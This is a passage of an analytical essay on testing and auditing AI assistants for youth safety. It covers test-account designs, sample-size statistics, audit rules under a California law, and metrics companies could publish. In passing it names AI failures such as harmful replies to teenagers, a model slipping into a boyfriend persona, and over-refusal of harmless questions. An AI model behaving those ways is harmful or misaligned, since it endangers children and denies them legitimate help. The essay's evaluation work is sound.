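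The effect on the other 88% depends on where they go. If they use other assistants just as much, excluding them reduces minors' overall exposure only if those assistants' rate of harmful replies is below the teen version's 1%. If half of them stop using assistants, the rest could face a rate of up to 2% before the total number of harmful replies exceeded the teen version's. An adults-only service is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that can't build a good teen version, if children have a safer alternative.

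### A test programme

Chatbots are easier to compare than video feeds in one respect, because a tester can send exactly the same message from every account. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, ran test accounts of different ages that either scrolled passively or interacted with videos. Their preliminary results showed minimal differences between what adults' and young people's accounts saw. A similar test of an assistant would need at least five kinds of account:

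- a declared 14-year-old who writes like one
- a declared 17-year-old who writes like one
- a declared 25-year-old who writes like an adult
- a declared 25-year-old who writes like a 14-year-old
- an account whose age signals conflict

The third account is an adult control, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT lacked. The fourth tests whether the assistant recognises a child who has lied about her age, a check that most audits of youth modes omit.

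Testers should then repeat each request in every feature, because a protection that works for typed text may be missing from another feature. A 14-year-old might type a question about fasting, speak it aloud, upload a photo of her stomach, ask for a web search, or mention the subject a week after the assistant saved a note about her diet.

Testers should also send the same request at different points in a conversation, such as the 1st, 50th and 150th message, because models can become less reliable in long chats. They should use some new accounts and some that are at least a month old. OpenAI says an age prediction can take two weeks, and its parental alerts may depend on how long the accounts have been linked, so a one-afternoon test would miss both.

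Testers should also send harmless requests and count how often the assistant refuses to answer teen accounts' questions about periods, coming out or the history of a war. They should include adults who are easy to mistake for children, such as a teacher preparing a worksheet or a novelist writing in a teenager's voice, and record how many the assistant restricts.

None of these tests shows whether families can find the settings. Several features in the June 2026 test of social networks were hard to find. Adam's Law requires operators to test their interfaces with representative samples of children and parents by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that.

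Companies have to repeat all of this whenever the model changes. The Chinese guidelines recommend a self-assessment for each model update, in which the company sets criteria, runs the tests, fixes what failed and checks the fixes. They don't set a pass mark for replies or a maximum share of minors who go undetected, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different results. Adam's Law requires operators to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

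### How many trials are enough

Suppose that testers hold 300 conversations from teen accounts and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Because none of the 300 test conversations failed, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in no more than about 1% of such conversations. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If one of the 300 had failed, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

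Comparing two models takes more conversations. Testers would need about 2,300 with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% after an update.

Independence matters as much as the number of trials. Thirty messages in one conversation aren't thirty independent trials, because a model that has slipped into playing a boyfriend will probably continue. In the extreme case, all the replies in a conversation succeed or fail together. Ten conversations of 30 messages would then count as only ten trials, and even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 26%. Slightly reworded copies of one prompt aren't independent trials either.

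Testers need many more conversations if they want separate results for each combination of account type, feature and topic. Five account types, six features and eight topics make 240 combinations, so 300 conversations for each would total 72,000. A script can run that many, and a language model can grade them if people check a random sample of its grades. Testers without such tools could pool the low-risk combinations and focus on the dangerous ones.

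### How a good average can hide a severe failure

Suppose an assistant passes 995 of 1,000 test conversations, or 99.5%. Most were about homework and hobbies, but 20 came from teenagers in immediate danger, and all five failures were among those 20. The assistant failed a quarter of the conversations in which failure could be fatal, which the overall pass rate doesn't show. Even if it had passed all 20, its true failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers should therefore report a separate result for each severe harm, based on at least 300 conversations involving that harm.

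Some failures are too rare for any such sample to detect reliably. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with suicidal teenagers, a test of 300 such conversations would miss the problem 97% of the time. On a service with 100,000 such conversations a year, the failure would happen about ten times a year.

To find rare failures, testers have to search for them by changing their wording and pushing where the model seems weakest. This can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the testers didn't choose their conversations at random. A company needs both kinds of test, and it shouldn't report the results of one as if they came from the other. It also needs reports from the public after release. Adam's Law requires operators to give outsiders a way to report incidents directly to them.

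### Who should test, and what they need to see

Companies are in the best position to test their own assistants. They can test before release, and only they can see the age category, the classifier's scores and the conversations of real teenagers. But they also decide what to publish, so a company whose teen version did badly on eating disorders could report results only for other topics.

Advocacy groups can publish what they like and see what a child sees, but they can't measure how many minors the assistant fails to identify, which requires knowing users' true ages. A company could recruit 300 families whose teenagers already use accounts with adult birth dates, then check how many of those accounts its system identifies as belonging to minors. If it missed 36 of the 300, or 12%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Families who volunteer may not be typical,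 but the result would still be better than anything OpenAI has published.

Commissioned auditors can in principle examine a company's internal workings and still judge it independently. Adam's Law requires a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for products released after that date, and another every two years. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

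One weakness of these audits is the two-year interval between them. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models on 6 August 2026 and published its first GPT-6 system card four weeks later, so an audit could describe a product that users no longer have. An operator must arrange an earlier audit if a substantial modification increases the risk to children, but the operator's own risk assessment determines whether it does.

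Another weakness is auditors' limited access. CalMatters' text of the law entitles them to the documentation they reasonably need, but the company may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The access clause doesn't mention test accounts or classifier scores. An auditor who reads only the company's documents may repeat the problem in the EU's first platform audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* traces that problem to methods from financial auditing, which check that a control exists and works at one moment. Those methods suit financial records better than a system that responds differently to each user.

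Documents and explanations supplied by a company can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. To address this, the paper proposes that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds, as academic researchers already do.

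The last weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Even an honest auditor may be reluctant to risk losing a client, and the auditor may judge the product by the client's own standard, as Alice did for Meta. Possible remedies include rotating audit firms and funding auditors publicly. It would be simpler for the regulator to write the test plan and the company to pay for the work.

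The California Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of a coalition of businesses, opposed the audit rules in an earlier version of the bill (CalChamber, 2026). It argued that there are too few AI auditors and that audits could expose confidential information. It also objected that nobody can say objectively what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child", because children differ so much. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to start audits later, and the final law allows more than two years. The objection about harm is a reason to write concrete test cases, as the psychiatrists did when they decided which prompts to ChatGPT warranted a crisis resource. Confidentiality is a weaker argument against publishing results, since an error rate reveals little about how a classifier works.

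Regulators can demand information that a company would rather withhold, but the final law gives California's attorney general less of it than earlier drafts did. The July version would have required annual audits and sent the full reports to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). It would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and had the attorney general publish a yearly report. Under the final text, the attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only "for cause", while the public gets a "high-level summary".

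In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media promoted a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have required independent audits and required the reports to be submitted to the state. They dropped it after child safety advocates and other groups criticised it and argued for the normal legislative process.

### What companies could publish

From July 2027, companies that admit minors in California must publish a child safety policy that describes their age checks, default settings and crisis procedures. The policy does not have to report how well these measures work, so a company could meet this duty by clearly describing a system that misses half of all minors.

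The following figures would let outsiders judge whether the system works:

- the share of minors it misses, for each year of age, and how the company established their true ages
- the share of adults it restricts, how many appeal, how many succeed and how long they wait
- the time between a credible statement of age and the first added protection
- a list of features that use the age category, and any that don't yet
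- the share of harmful replies in the teen version, by topic and severity, with the number of test conversations
- the share of crisis conversations in which the assistant names a crisis line, and how the company decides which conversations count
- the share of harmless questions from teenagers that it refuses
- the share of high-risk conversations that trigger a parental alert, and how long the alert takes

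The company should give a date and model version for each figure, and publish the same figures after every major update so that it can't leave out the ones that got worse. It should also release part of the test set so that others can repeat the tests, and keep the rest secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it.

Some details of how a classifier detects minors should stay private. If a company revealed that its classifier relies heavily on messages sent during school hours, teenagers would learn to wait until the evening. The company could still publish the share of minors the classifier misses, because a 14-year-old couldn't use that figure to avoid detection.
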